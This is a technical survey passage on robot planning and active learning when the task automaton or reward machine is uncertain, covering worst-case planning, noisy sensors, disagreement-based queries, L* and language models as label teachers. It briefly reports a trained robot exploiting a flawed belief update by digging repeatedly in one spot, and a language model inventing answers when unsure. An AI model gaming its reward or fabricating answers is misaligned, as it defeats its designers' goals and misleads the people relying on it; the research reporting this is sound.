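These criteria can lead to different choices even in the two-letter example. Suppose the eight candidates are equally likely and an episode has three steps. Success earns a reward of 1, and each a reduces the reward by 0.2 because charging takes time. The robot finds out only at the end whether it succeeded. It has eight possible traces, but aab, aba, baa and bab do no better than bba on any of the measures below.

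| Trace | Candidates satisfied | Average reward | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| bba | 7 | 0.675 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| abb | 6 | 0.55 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| bbb | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

The trace aaa succeeds under every candidate, so it always earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The trace bba fails only under candidate 7, so it earns 0.8 with probability 7/8 and −0.2 with probability 1/8, an average of 0.675. This is the highest expected reward of any trace. If the other seven candidates stayed equally likely, bba would keep the highest expected reward until candidate 7's probability reached about 0.22, when abb would overtake it. The trace aaa has the best worst-case reward and the highest probability of success.

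The minimax-regret choice is also aaa. If candidate 7 is right, bbb earns 1 and bba earns −0.2, so choosing bba has a regret of 1.2. The robot can lower its largest expected regret further by choosing at random, with probability 0.8 for aaa and 0.2 for bbb, which makes its expected regret 0.48 under every candidate.

All eight candidates are equally likely, so the robot has no single most likely candidate to plan for. If it plans for candidate 5, it chooses bbb and expects to earn 1, although bbb earns only 0.5 on average across the eight. If it plans for candidate 1, it may choose abb, bab or bba, since each earns 0.8 under that candidate.

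A compromise is to average over only the worst part of the distribution. The average for bba is 0.3 over the worst quarter of the candidates, which is lower than the average for aaa, but 0.55 over the worst half, which is higher. A designer can set how cautious the robot should be by choosing the fraction.

### Planning with a set of formulas

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, plan for a posterior over temporal-logic formulas, such as one inferred from demonstrations. An episode scores 1 for each formula it satisfies and −1 for each one it violates. Four criteria combine the scores:

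- *most likely* counts only the most probable formula;
- *maximum coverage* counts every formula equally;
- *minimum regret* weights each formula by its probability;
- *chance constrained* uses the same weights but keeps only the most probable formulas, adding them in order until their total probability reaches 1 − δ.

Despite its name, the third criterion isn't minimax regret. It maximises the probability of satisfying the task.

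In one test, an agent had to avoid one corner of a small map and visit another, which could be any of three corners, with probabilities 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. Under the most-likely criterion, the agent always visited the first corner but not necessarily the others. Under maximum coverage and minimum regret, it visited all three. With δ = 0.3, the planner dropped the formula for the second corner, and the agent always visited the first and third.

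A second test used three conflicting formulas. Two of them, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, required the agent to avoid a corner that the third, with probability 0.8, required it to visit. Maximum coverage satisfied the first two, so it had only a 20 percent chance of completing the task, while minimum regret satisfied the third. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when different experts have supplied the formulas. Satisfying more formulas makes sense in that case because each one expresses what someone wants, but the number satisfied matters little if the formulas are guesses about a single task.

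To plan, Shah and colleagues turn each formula into a machine whose states record what the robot still has to do. They then combine the machines, starting from the initial states and keeping only the combinations they reach. In their example, both formulas forbid one event, T. The first, with probability 0.3, also requires W1 and then W2, while the second, with probability 0.7, requires only W2. The two machines have four and three states, but just five of the twelve combinations can occur:

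- nothing has happened yet, and the reward is 0;
- W1 has happened, and the reward is still 0;
- W2 came after W1, which satisfies both formulas and earns 1;
- W2 came first, which satisfies only the second formula and earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4;
- T happened before either formula was satisfied, which earns −1.

The result is a single reward machine, so any method for one known machine also works here. The follow-up *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives a similar example with a plate, a bowl and a fork, where two formulas again have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The best plan is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone.

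The robot experiment used a posterior computed from 30 of the table-setting demonstrations described earlier. A robot arm had to place eight objects, and 6,720 placement sequences obey the ordering rule for the plates and bowl. The posterior contained 25 formulas, of which the correct one was the fourth most probable. Combining all 25 gave a machine with 3,025 states, and including which objects were in place raised the planner's total to 774,400. Shah and colleagues trained a policy for each criterion and ran each policy 20 times on the robot and 20,000 times in simulation.

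| Criterion | Formulas | Machine states | Violations on the robot | Violations in simulation | Different sequences in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the ordering rules, so the policy trained on it broke that rule in about half of the simulated runs. Adding a few more formulas removed nearly all the violations. Going from 4 formulas to 25 made the machine almost seven times larger and prevented only two more violations in 20,000 runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

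With δ = 0.3, the planner kept three formulas, so it must have left out the correct one. It still did well, presumably because the three formulas together included the missing rule. The task also suited caution, since the robot loses nothing by following an extra ordering rule. In the two-letter example, by contrast, satisfying every candidate takes two more charges than bba.

### Planning for the worst candidate

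Work on worst-case or risk-averse planning over sets of reward machines is hard to find. The closest papers deal with uncertainty about the environment. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), for example, looks for a robust strategy when the effects of actions are uncertain, but the formula to satisfy is known. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) looks for one policy with low regret in every environment in a candidate set. The thesis also develops risk-averse planning for a prior over environments, which guards against both bad luck and a wrong model.

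These methods could also apply to automata. Combining the states turns k reward machines into k decision problems that have the same states and actions and differ only in their rewards.

However, the planner must keep each candidate fixed for the whole episode. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that efficient robust planning is possible if the uncertainty is independent between states. Automata don't fit this assumption well. Suppose the planner tracks one uncertain automaton instead of eight candidates and lets an adversary choose each transition separately at each step. On aaa, the automaton can then stay in the accepting state on the second a, as in candidate 1, and return to the start on the third, as in candidate 3. No single candidate does both, but the planner concludes that aaa may fail. Every other trace can fail too, so it chooses bbb, which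 at least carries no penalty. Tracking all eight candidates avoids this mistake.

When the environment involves chance, the planner must compute each candidate's expected reward before taking the minimum over candidates. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether an episode satisfies candidate A or candidate B. The probability of satisfying both is 0, but the probability of success is 1/2 whichever candidate is right, so the worst case is 1/2. A linear program can optimise the worst case by maximising a number z, subject to each candidate's expected reward being at least z. Subtracting V*(h) from each candidate's expected reward before taking the minimum gives minimax regret instead.

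Several policies can also tie in the worst case. If every episode had to include exactly one visit to the charger, bba, abb and bab would all have a worst case of −0.2, although they satisfy seven, six and five candidates respectively. *Best-Effort Policies* proposes breaking such ties by choosing a policy that also does as well as possible in less hostile conditions.

### When the machine is known but its state is not

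A robot with poor sensors may know the task exactly and still not know how much of it is done. This differs from not knowing which candidate automaton is right. The right candidate stays the same across episodes, so evidence about it accumulates, whereas the automaton's state resets each episode and the robot has to infer it again from new sensor readings.

The robot can keep a belief B, which gives the probability of each machine state. After each step, it computes

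B′(q) = Σ B(p) × P(L),

where the sum runs over every state p and set of events L that lead from p to q, and P(L) is the probability of those events given the sensor reading.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* uses the coffee task as an example. Two of the grid's 108 cells have coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time. When the sensor fires, the robot's belief that it has coffee rises from almost 0 to only 0.65, because false alarms from the 106 cells without machines are about half as common as true detections.

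If the robot stays where it is and gets the same reading twice more, the update raises the belief to 0.88 and then 0.96. This is wrong because the update treats each step as a fresh chance of finding coffee, when the cell either has a coffee machine or doesn't. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, show the same error in a task where a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't tell gold from pyrite. At a cell with a 30 percent chance of gold, the update gives a belief of 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten. The trained robot exploited this by digging repeatedly in the same place.

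Li and colleagues compared this update with two alternatives. The simplest method guesses which events occurred and ignores the uncertainty. It led a simulated car to reverse through red lights, because the car's only camera faced forwards and the light was never in view. The other alternative trains a model to estimate the machine's state from the whole history, which lets it learn that repeated readings are related. It performed well in all four test environments, and its robot dug in several different cells. But it needs training episodes with the true machine states, which may be hard to get.

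The robot may also have to learn the machine from noisy events. PROB-IRM does this in a loop. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) introduced the method, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) extended it.

1. For each noisy trace, draw ten possible versions of what really happened.
2. Use a logic-based solver to find a machine that balances simplicity against the number of versions it gets wrong.
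3. Train a policy that sees the robot's surroundings and its belief over the machine's states.
4. At the end of each episode, compare the belief with whether the episode succeeded, failed or was unfinished, which the robot observes without error. If the average mismatch is too large, learn a new machine.

The 2026 tests covered three office tasks and three in which an agent touches moving coloured balls in a required order. In most of them, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy. When the noisy sensors were 90 percent reliable, PROB-IRM did about as well as an agent that had the correct machine from the start, though it took longer to train. At 80 percent, it fell behind on the hardest office task, visiting four places in order. In tests of different sequence lengths at this noise level, its performance was high for up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped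 sharply at five, because long successful runs are rarely recorded without errors. A learner that ignored sensor noise did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

In one experiment where every sensor was noisy, the learned machine worked better than the handwritten one. An episode ended once the belief that the task was finished reached one half, and false alarms kept raising that belief. The belief rose more slowly with the learned machine, so fewer episodes ended too early.

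PROB-IRM handles uncertainty about the machine's state, but it keeps only one machine at a time. A learner that is also uncertain which machine is correct could hold a probability for each pair of a candidate and one of its states, which makes 16 probabilities for the eight two-state candidates. These are enough to compute the expected reward of the next step, but planning further ahead with them is much harder than planning with known states.

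### When caution fails

Adding candidates can only lower a trace's worst-case reward or leave it unchanged. If the learner allows up to three states in the two-letter example, 260 languages fit the two observed traces instead of eight, and 81 of them reject aaa. Every trace now fails under some candidate, so its worst-case reward is the penalty for its a's. The worst-case robot therefore chooses bbb, which has no a's and so no penalty, even though only 102 of the 260 languages accept it. Maximizing expected reward is less sensitive to added candidates. With all 260 languages equally likely, it still selects bba, which averages 0.48, compared with 0.39 for bbb and 0.09 for aaa.

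If the candidate automata have no size limit, a robot that must satisfy every automaton consistent with the observed traces can only repeat past successes. In many tasks it also has no safe default action, because standing still can count as a failure.

Dropping improbable candidates makes the worst case useful again, but the result depends on the cutoff. Under the size penalty used earlier, the eight two-state candidates hold 74 percent of the probability among automata with up to three states. With δ = 0.3, the learner keeps only these eight, and aaa looks completely safe even though its probability of failure under that prior is 8 percent.

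If the task is to visit the charger exactly once, the cautious choice, aaa, is the worst one, because it fails and incurs a loss of 0.6, while bba succeeds. The robot would have avoided a risk under candidate 7 but taken a bigger one that appears under none of its candidates. The solver check for unanimous votes would have revealed this second risk, because a three-state automaton that rejects aaa fits the data.

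Caution can also stop the robot from learning. Murjani and Patel give the example of a freight planner who believes that delays persist and so avoids a route for one period after each late delivery. The planner therefore never records whether a delay would have persisted. Similarly, a robot that always performs aaa will succeed whichever of the eight candidates is right, so all eight will stay equally likely. A single episode of bba would either rule out candidate 7 or prove it right. If it proved candidate 7 right, the robot would lose 0.2 once and could then earn 1 in every later episode by performing bbb.

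## Choosing the next episode by disagreement

If a robot can spare an episode, or ask its operator a question, it should pick a trace on which the candidate automata disagree. The best choice is usually the trace that splits them most evenly, because either answer then rules out about half of them.

### How much an answer is worth

Expected information gain measures how far an answer should reduce the posterior entropy. Write t for the trace, y for its label and p for the total probability of the candidates that accept t. The gain is

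I(t) = H(h) − [p × H(h | y = success) + (1 − p) × H(h | y = failure)],

where H(h) is the entropy now and the bracket is its average after the answer. Information is symmetric, so the label tells us as much about the candidate as the candidate tells us about the label:

I(t) = H(y) − H(y | h).

If labels contain no errors, each candidate fixes the label of every trace. The last term is then zero, which leaves

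I(t) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The learner therefore only needs the vote split. The gain is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote.

| Trace | Candidates that accept it | Expected gain | Candidates left on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 bit | 4 |
| aa | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 bit | 4 |
| ab | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 bit | 4 |
| ba | all but 7 and 8 | 0.81 bits | 5 |
| bb | 5, 7 | 0.81 bits | 5 |
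| aaa | all | 0 bits | 8 |

The traces b, aa and ab each test a different undecided transition, so their labels are independent and together identify one of the eight. Information gains do not always add up like this. After the five labelled traces used earlier, 17 of the 23 remaining languages accept ba and 17 accept aaa, so under a uniform prior the label of either trace gives 0.83 bits. But none of the 23 rejects both, so once the learner knows the label of ba, the label of aaa gives only 0.69 bits on average. The learner has to recompute the gains after every answer. The gains also depend on the prior, and under the size penalty the label of ba gives only 0.30 bits.

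With reward machines, one episode can give more than one bit of information, because it returns a sequence of rewards that may split the candidates into many groups.

The halving algorithm, a standard method in learning theory, relies on the same arithmetic. It predicts each label by a majority vote of the remaining candidates. Every wrong prediction removes at least half of them, so a learner that starts with N candidates, one of them right, makes at most log₂ N mistakes. But this reduction is guaranteed only on traces where the majority is wrong. A learner that chooses its own traces can halve the candidates with any answer, as long as some trace splits them evenly. Sometimes no trace does. For example, if each candidate accepts exactly one trace, its own passcode, a failed attempt removes only one candidate.

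### Committees instead of the full list

Counting votes exactly requires a list of all the candidates. In *Query by committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed a method that needs less computation. It trains a committee of learners on the same data and picks the query on which they disagree most. In the high-low game, one of two simple problems they analysed, the learner has to locate a hidden threshold. Random queries soon become nearly useless because after n of them the threshold lies in a gap about 1/n wide, and the next one rarely falls inside it. The committee members all place the threshold inside the gap, so a query between them always narrows it. The gain per query stays above zero, and the error falls exponentially with the number of queries.

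*Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) uses the committee to filter a random stream of inputs. It shows that with two members the error falls exponentially whenever the information gain has a positive lower bound. Two members drawn from the posterior disagree about a trace with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 1/2 for b, 3/8 for ba and 0 for aaa. A learner that asks only about traces on which the two disagree therefore favours traces that split the posterior evenly, without counting votes. But the information gain may not have a positive lower bound for automata. In the passcode example, the gain per query approaches zero as the number of candidates grows.

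### Evolving the automata and the questions together

*Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) uses a committee of two. The algorithm evolves one population of DFAs and another of sentences (the paper's term for traces).

1. Evolve the DFAs for a fixed number of generations. A DFA's fitness is the share of labelled sentences that it classifies correctly, and the smaller DFA wins a tie. The DFAs evolve in two separate groups, which helps to keep them different.
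2. Take the best DFA from each group.
3. Evolve sentences on which these DFAs disagree.
4. Ask the target for the label of the best sentence, add it to the data and return to step 1.

With k DFAs on the committee, a sentence has the fitness

f = 1 − 2 × |0.5 − (c₁ + … + c_k) / k|,

where c_j is 1 if DFA j accepts the sentence and 0 if it rejects it. Like information gain, this is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, but it falls off in a straight line, so ba would score 0.5 with the eight candidates as the committee. With k = 2 the fitness can only be 0 or 1. Evolution then gets no hint that a sentence is close to splitting the pair, and Bongard and Lipson expect a larger committee to work better.

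They tested the algorithm on 3,720 random target DFAs: 1,200 each with 4, 8 and 16 states, and 120 with 32. Each learner had access to labels for between 1 and 20 percent of all binary strings up to a certain length, from 2 strings in the easiest setting to 3,276 in the largest. They compared the algorithm with evidence-driven state merging, a hill climber designed by Lucas and Reynolds, and a version of the same evolutionary algorithm that used random strings instead of evolved ones.

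On targets with 4 states, the active learner beat all three. On those with 8 and 16 states it was about as accurate as the hill climber, and on those with 32 states it was about as accurate as state merging. The same algorithm did poorly on every size above 4 states when it used random sentences. This comparison is the cleanest evidence for choosing by disagreement, since only the choice of sentences differed. The hill climber also used random sentences but did much better, so Bongard and Lipson conclude that their search for DFAs is the weak part. They suggest replacing it with a stronger method, such as state merging.

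State merging did well on the large targets partly because most random DFAs with 32 states accept between 40 and 60 percent of strings, the range in which it works best. Bongard and Lipson therefore built 15 more targets that accept 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent. On the 8-state target that accepts 10 percent, state merging averaged 62 percent accuracy and the active learner 93 percent when given labels for a fifth of the strings. A DFA that rejects everything would score about 90 percent on this target, so the active learner did only slightly better than that and state merging did much worse. With 32 states and labels for 5 or 6 percent of the strings, the active learner was significantly more accurate than state merging at every acceptance rate except 40 percent.

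Random sentences are a bad way to learn about rare successes. One standard test language accepts 2.4 percent of strings, so a learner would need about 4,167 random sentences to see 100 successes. If the committee disagrees about a sentence, at least one fairly accurate DFA predicts the rarer label, so that label is more likely than usual. In the experiments, the evolved sentences produced a more even mix of labels on the largest targets. Robots often face the same imbalance, because aimless wandering rarely completes a task.

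### Bisecting a sample of solver solutions

In the 2026 work on raw state trajectories, Shehab and colleagues choose which parts of an expert's behaviour to examine. As in their earlier method, each constraint for the SAT solver comes from two histories that end in the same cell but lead the expert to act differently. The number of histories grows exponentially with length, so the learner starts with short ones and extends them selectively.

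1. Solve the problem for all histories up to a short length l, and sample some of the solutions.
2. For each sampled machine, pick a state at random and search for pairs of histories of length l + 1 that end in the same cell and, according to this machine, in that state. Collect up to 10,000 pairs.
3. Score each pair by running it through all the sampled machines. Count how many put the two histories in the same state and how many put them in different states. The score is the smaller count.
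4. Query the expert's policy for the 250 pairs with the highest scores.
5. Turn every pair with different behaviour into a constraint and solve again, keeping the solver's earlier work.
6. Stop if the remaining machines differ only in the names of their states and events. Otherwise raise l by one and return to step 2.

The score is highest for a pair of histories that half the sampled machines put in the same state and half put in different states. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, every machine that puts them in the same state is wrong, which eliminates half the candidates. If the expert behaves identically, no machine is ruled out, because two different states can call for the same actions. A better score would also account for how likely the expert is to behave differently.

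The first test was the pick-up-and-deliver task, in which the robot must also avoid a danger zone. The learner started with 10,000 of the solutions that three-step histories did not rule out. With 100 machines in the sample, the learner had narrowed the solutions to the true machine and its renamings in all 15 trials by the time histories reached 12 steps. With 50 machines, this took up to 18 steps. A baseline that chose pairs at random had found no useful constraint by 20 steps.

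The task in the second test was to patrol four rooms in order, and the learner started from the 1,152 solutions left by six-step histories. By 13 steps, 29 of 30 trials had converged with a sample of 200 machines, and 25 of 30 with a sample of 100. The random baseline still had 378 solutions on average. The next table compares the active method with using every history up to nine steps, which also leaves only the true machine and its renamings.

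| | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs with different behaviour | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The active method spent 2,350 seconds solving the initial problem, 1,128 seconds finding good pairs, and only about a minute more solving with the extra constraints. Like the earlier method, it needs the expert's exact action probabilities, which a person demonstrating the task can't provide.

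### Whether the most even split is worth finding

Random queries did badly in both studies, but a learner can avoid them without searching for the best split. It can pick any two candidates and query a trace that distinguishes them, which eliminates at least one of the two and usually many others. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) compares several ways of doing this with temporal-logic formulas. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the data, as many as 5.1 million before filtering. It then compares its current hypothesis with one other formula at a time and queries a simulated teacher about a trace on which they differ. If no such trace exists, it drops the other formula without a query.

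When the learner worked through all the rivals, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs for each ordering of the rivals. On the 20 targets without an environment, taking the smallest rivals first required an average of 16.2 labels, including 10 for random traces at the start. Choosing the rival whose trace split the candidates most evenly lowered the average to 15.7, a reduction of 3 percent. The reduction was even smaller in four simulated environments. The ten initial labels had presumably ruled out most of the candidates already, which left little to gain from a better order.

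The order matters much more if the learner stops early. Roy and Huang also tried a version that looked at only three rivals per round and stopped if none of them led to a question. Without an environment, it succeeded in all 100 runs when it preferred even splits, but in only 64 when it started with the rivals closest to its hypothesis. The closest rivals were often the same formula written differently, so the learner stopped while real alternatives remained. In the environments, it succeeded in 64 of 80 runs with even splits and in 40 or 41 with the other orders.

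### When the robot has to produce the trace

An operator can answer a question about any trace, but a robot can test a trace only by performing it, so it can only use traces that its environment allows. In one of Roy and Huang's environments, for example, a taxi can only deliver a passenger after picking one up, so no episode distinguishes "deliver" from "pick up, then deliver".

Actions can also have random outcomes, and the robot then chooses a policy instead of a trace. If it knows how its actions work and sees a label only at the end, the expected gain of a policy π is

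Σ P(t | π) × I(t),

summed over the traces t that may result. Suppose the robot tries to perform b but ends up at the charger one time in five. The attempt is worth 0.8 bits, because the trace a is already settled. The planner from the previous section can maximise this sum directly. Its combined states record which candidates accept, so it only has to replace the task's reward with I(t) at the end of the episode.

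However, an answer that provides more bits of information is not always more useful. In the three-step example from the previous section, success gives a reward of 1, each a subtracts 0.2, and the robot's best trace is bba, with an average reward of 0.675. Suppose the operator answers one question before the robot starts.

| Question | Best trace after "yes" | Best trace after "no" | Expected reward |
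|---|---|---|---|
| Does b succeed? | bbb, earning 1 | bba, earning 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Does ab succeed? | abb, earning 0.8 | bba, earning 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Does aa succeed? | bba, earning 0.8 | bba, earning 0.55 on average | 0.675 |

Each of the three answers gives 1 bit of information. But the answer about aa does not improve the robot's choice, since bba is at least as good as any other trace either way.

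If nobody is there to ask, the robot can perform bbb, which succeeds under the same candidates as b. This earns an average of only 0.5 in the first episode but 0.9 in each later one. Starting with bba earns 0.675 in the first episode and 0.825 in each later one, because its outcome shows whether candidate 7 is right. Over three episodes, bba earns slightly more in total, 2.325 against 2.3. Over four, bbb earns more, 3.2 against 3.15, and its lead grows with each further episode. So the value of an experiment depends on how many episodes are left to use the result.

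A robot should not run an experiment that could do lasting damage just because the candidates disagree about its outcome. It can limit itself to traces whose worst outcome is tolerable under every candidate that still has a serious chance of being right. These traces may not distinguish some of the candidates, and the robot should ask the operator about those.

### How Angluin's L* differs

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) also chooses the traces it wants labels for, but it never compares candidates. It fills in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, where every entry is the label of the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state. The learner keeps asking for labels until the table has two properties:

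- if it extends a prefix by one symbol, the new row matches the row of some prefix already chosen as a state;
- if two prefixes have identical rows, their rows are still identical after any further symbol.

The learner can then read a DFA off the table. It asks the teacher whether the DFA is right, which is called an equivalence query. If not, the teacher returns a trace on which the DFA is wrong, and the learner adds this trace and its prefixes to the table.

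In the two-letter example, L* asks about b, aa and ab, like a learner that looks for even splits. If b fails and the other two succeed, L* proposes candidate 1. If the real task accepts the traces that start with a, the teacher may return ba. L* then needs labels for eight more traces to complete its table: bb, baa, bab, aaa, aba, bba, baaa and baba. A learner that compares all languages with up to three states has six languages left after ba, and it can tell them apart with two or three more questions, chosen from bb, baa and bba.

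With the extra labels, L* needs no solver and no limit on the number of states, and the number of labels grows only polynomially. But it needs a teacher who can label any trace and recognise a correct automaton. Without such a teacher, learners usually replace the equivalence query with random tests, which can miss important errors. Roy and Huang ran random tests on the wrong formulas that their early-stopping version had returned. Without an environment, 60 random traces exposed all 44 wrong formulas, but in the environments, 300 random runs exposed only 21 of 135.

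### Asking which of two traces is better

People may find it easier to compare two traces than to label one, but a comparison gives less information. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that nobody prefers a failed trace to a successful one. If the operator prefers aa to b, this rules out candidates 7 and 8, which accept b and reject aa. Six of the eight candidates remain, whereas a label for either trace would have left four.

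Their learner finds the labelling question and the comparison that would each leave the fewest candidates after the worst answer. It then picks between them according to what each kind costs and how useful it has been so far. On a version of the water-and-recharging task, each label saved took about two extra comparisons. This ratio varied a lot across a standard set of seven small DFAs. When a label cost eight times as much as a comparison, using 9.1 comparisons for one DFA reduced the labels from 11.4 to 4.2 and halved the total cost. For another, using 78.7 comparisons reduced the labels from 18.7 to 12.2 but raised the total cost by about 18 percent.

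*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces REMAP, a variant of L* in which the teacher compares traces instead of labeling them. REMAP therefore fills the table with variables. If the teacher says that two traces are equally good, REMAP merges their variables, and otherwise it records which variable is larger. Once the table has the two properties above, it yields an automaton whose states and transitions are fixed but whose outputs are still variables. This symbolic hypothesis represents a set of automata, one for each way to choose outputs that fit the comparisons. For example, suppose the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the teacher prefers the trace a to the empty trace. A two-state hypothesis then represents three machines, with rewards of 0 and 0.5, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 1.

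A solver picks one of these machines for an equivalence query. If the machine is wrong, the teacher returns a trace and its correct reward. REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine after at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries, where n is the number of states and r is the number of possible rewards. It did so in tests on 14 reward machines for office and crafting tasks. When random traces replaced the equivalence query, the share of correct machines approached 100 percent as the number of traces grew.

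REMAP keeps alternatives open for the rewards but not for the structure, and it sorts all the traces in its table instead of looking for informative comparisons. It also needs a perfectly consistent teacher who can give exact rewards for counterexamples, even though the method is meant to spare people from giving numbers.

### Language models as teachers

A language model can answer many simple questions about a task described in words. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi et al., 2024) combines such answers with DISS, which guesses labels from demonstrations. In each round of DISS, a solver finds two of the smallest DFAs that fit the labels so far, and the learner queries the model about a trace on which they differ. The model may answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The learner ignores an "unsure" and tries another trace.

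The test used the task in which a robot must avoid lava, recharge, and dry off first if it is wet. The learner received two demonstrations and a description that contained either all three rules or only the first two. The language model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. When the learner asked the model no questions, the search never found a DFA that scored as well as the true task. With up to 32 questions per round, it often did, and many runs found exactly the right DFA. Even when the description contained all three rules, the learner still needed the demonstrations and 5 to 15 rounds, perhaps because the model made mistakes. In a published transcript, the model accepts some traces after checking only one of the rules. Current models are far more capable and would probably do better.

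Allowing "unsure" improved the results, since the model otherwise tended to make up an answer after concluding in its reasoning that the answer was unclear. Comparing candidates worked at least as well as L* in every setting. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues explain that L* queries many traces that hardly matter, and that each query is another chance for a wrong answer. But L* needs a yes or no to every query, so the experiment treated "unsure" as "no", which made the comparison slightly unfair to L*.

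### Signs that the questions have gone wrong

Choosing by disagreement works only as well as the set of candidates it starts from. If a solver returns only candidates 1 to 4, which all reject b, querying b seems useless. The learner queries aa and ab, which leaves one candidate, and stops. If candidate 5 is correct, both traces succeed and the learner settles on candidate 1, which is wrong about b. Copies of the same automaton cause a similar problem because they add votes without adding alternatives. The candidate set may be too narrow if its members agree on nearly every trace after only a few labels, or if the answers often go against a large majority. The learner can also run the solver check for unanimous votes before it stops.

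Wrong answers are harder to notice when the set of questions is efficient, because no answer can be checked against the others. In the two-letter example, every combination of answers to b, aa and ab fits exactly one of the eight candidates, so a wrong answer leads to the wrong automaton without any contradiction. With a hard version space, a single error removes the true candidate for good. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, the chance of at least one error is 14 percent in three questions and 64 percent in twenty.

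With a soft likelihood, a wrong label doesn't eliminate the true candidate, but H(y | h) is no longer zero. If 10 percent of labels are wrong, an even split yields 0.53 bits instead of 1. After one answer about b, asking about b again yields 0.21 bits, so the learner should ask about aa and ab before going back to check the answer about b. If the operator has misunderstood the task, repeating a question will only produce the same wrong answer, and a different trace that tests the same transition is a better check. Instead of using a soft likelihood, Shah and colleagues use the solver to find a set of answers that contradict one another and drop them. In their experiment, the learner needed more questions as errors became more frequent.

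Wrong hints can also make the learner discard the correct automaton. Roy and Huang let the simulated teacher say what kind of rule was missing, such as an ordering or a forbidden event. When the learner used correct hints to narrow the search, it needed up to 16 percent fewer labels. When the hints were wrong, its success rate fell from 100 percent to between 54 and 74 percent. If it used hints only to decide which rival automata to compare first, wrong hints did no harm as long as it still worked through all of them.

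Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share, such as accepting aaa in the exactly-once task. If the learner also considers three-state automata, with the size penalty as its prior, the expected information from testing aaa rises from 0 to about 0.4 bits. A learner can guard against shared mistakes by occasionally widening the class or by running a few episodes on random traces. The random traces also give a fair test of its predictions, unlike the traces chosen for disagreement, which are the hard cases.

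## What it costs, and when one automaton is enough

Each extra state allowed in the automata gives the learner many more candidates to find, plan for and tell apart. Whether this extra work is worthwhile depends mostly on the resources needed to run an episode.

### How fast the candidates multiply

Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit, in *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*, counted the languages that need exactly n states.

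| States needed | Over two letters | Over three letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 24 | 112 |
| 3 | 1,028 | 41,928 |
| 4 | 56,014 | 26,617,614 |
| 5 | 3,705,306 | not computed |
| 6 | 286,717,796 | not computed |

For ten states over two letters, their bounds put the number between about 4.9 × 10^13 and 2.8 × 10^17.

A larger alphabet has a similar effect. *Counting distinct n-state DFAs* (2024) gives 26 languages with at most two states over two letters, 482 over four and 130,562 over eight. Each new letter adds n transitions with n possible targets each, which multiplies the number of transition tables by n^n, or 256 for four states. Reward machines often have large alphabets because a letter can be any set of events that happen together. The office task of Neider and colleagues has seven events, so it has 2^7 = 128 possible letters, though few of them occur. Recording fewer events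 reduces the computation needed for the search, but makes the learner more likely to miss an event that matters.

The number of labels needed grows much more slowly than the number of candidates, because a well-chosen label can halve the list. Sixteen perfectly even splits would identify any of the 57,068 languages over two letters that need at most four states. For a language that needs ten states, the bounds above imply between 46 and 58 such splits. A learner with a good source of labels will therefore usually run out of computing time before it runs out of labels.

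### Why counting is at least as hard as finding

Without a size limit, finding a consistent DFA is trivial because the prefix tree is one. With a limit of k states, the problem is NP-complete. In *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) proved this for two-letter alphabets after finding errors in the published proofs.

Their proof turns a logic formula into traces. Some force a consistent DFA to form a single loop on the letter a, with one state for each clause and each variable of the formula. Others force b to lead from each clause's state to the state of a variable in that clause. A second b leads to the accepting state if the variable is true and to a rejecting state if it is false. A consistent DFA of this size exists exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula.

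Counting the consistent DFAs with at most k states also determines whether any exist. A rough count is enough for this if it distinguishes zero from one. A fair sampler returns a DFA whenever one exists, so it also solves the search problem. Counting and fair sampling are therefore at least as hard as finding one DFA, and exact counting may be much harder.

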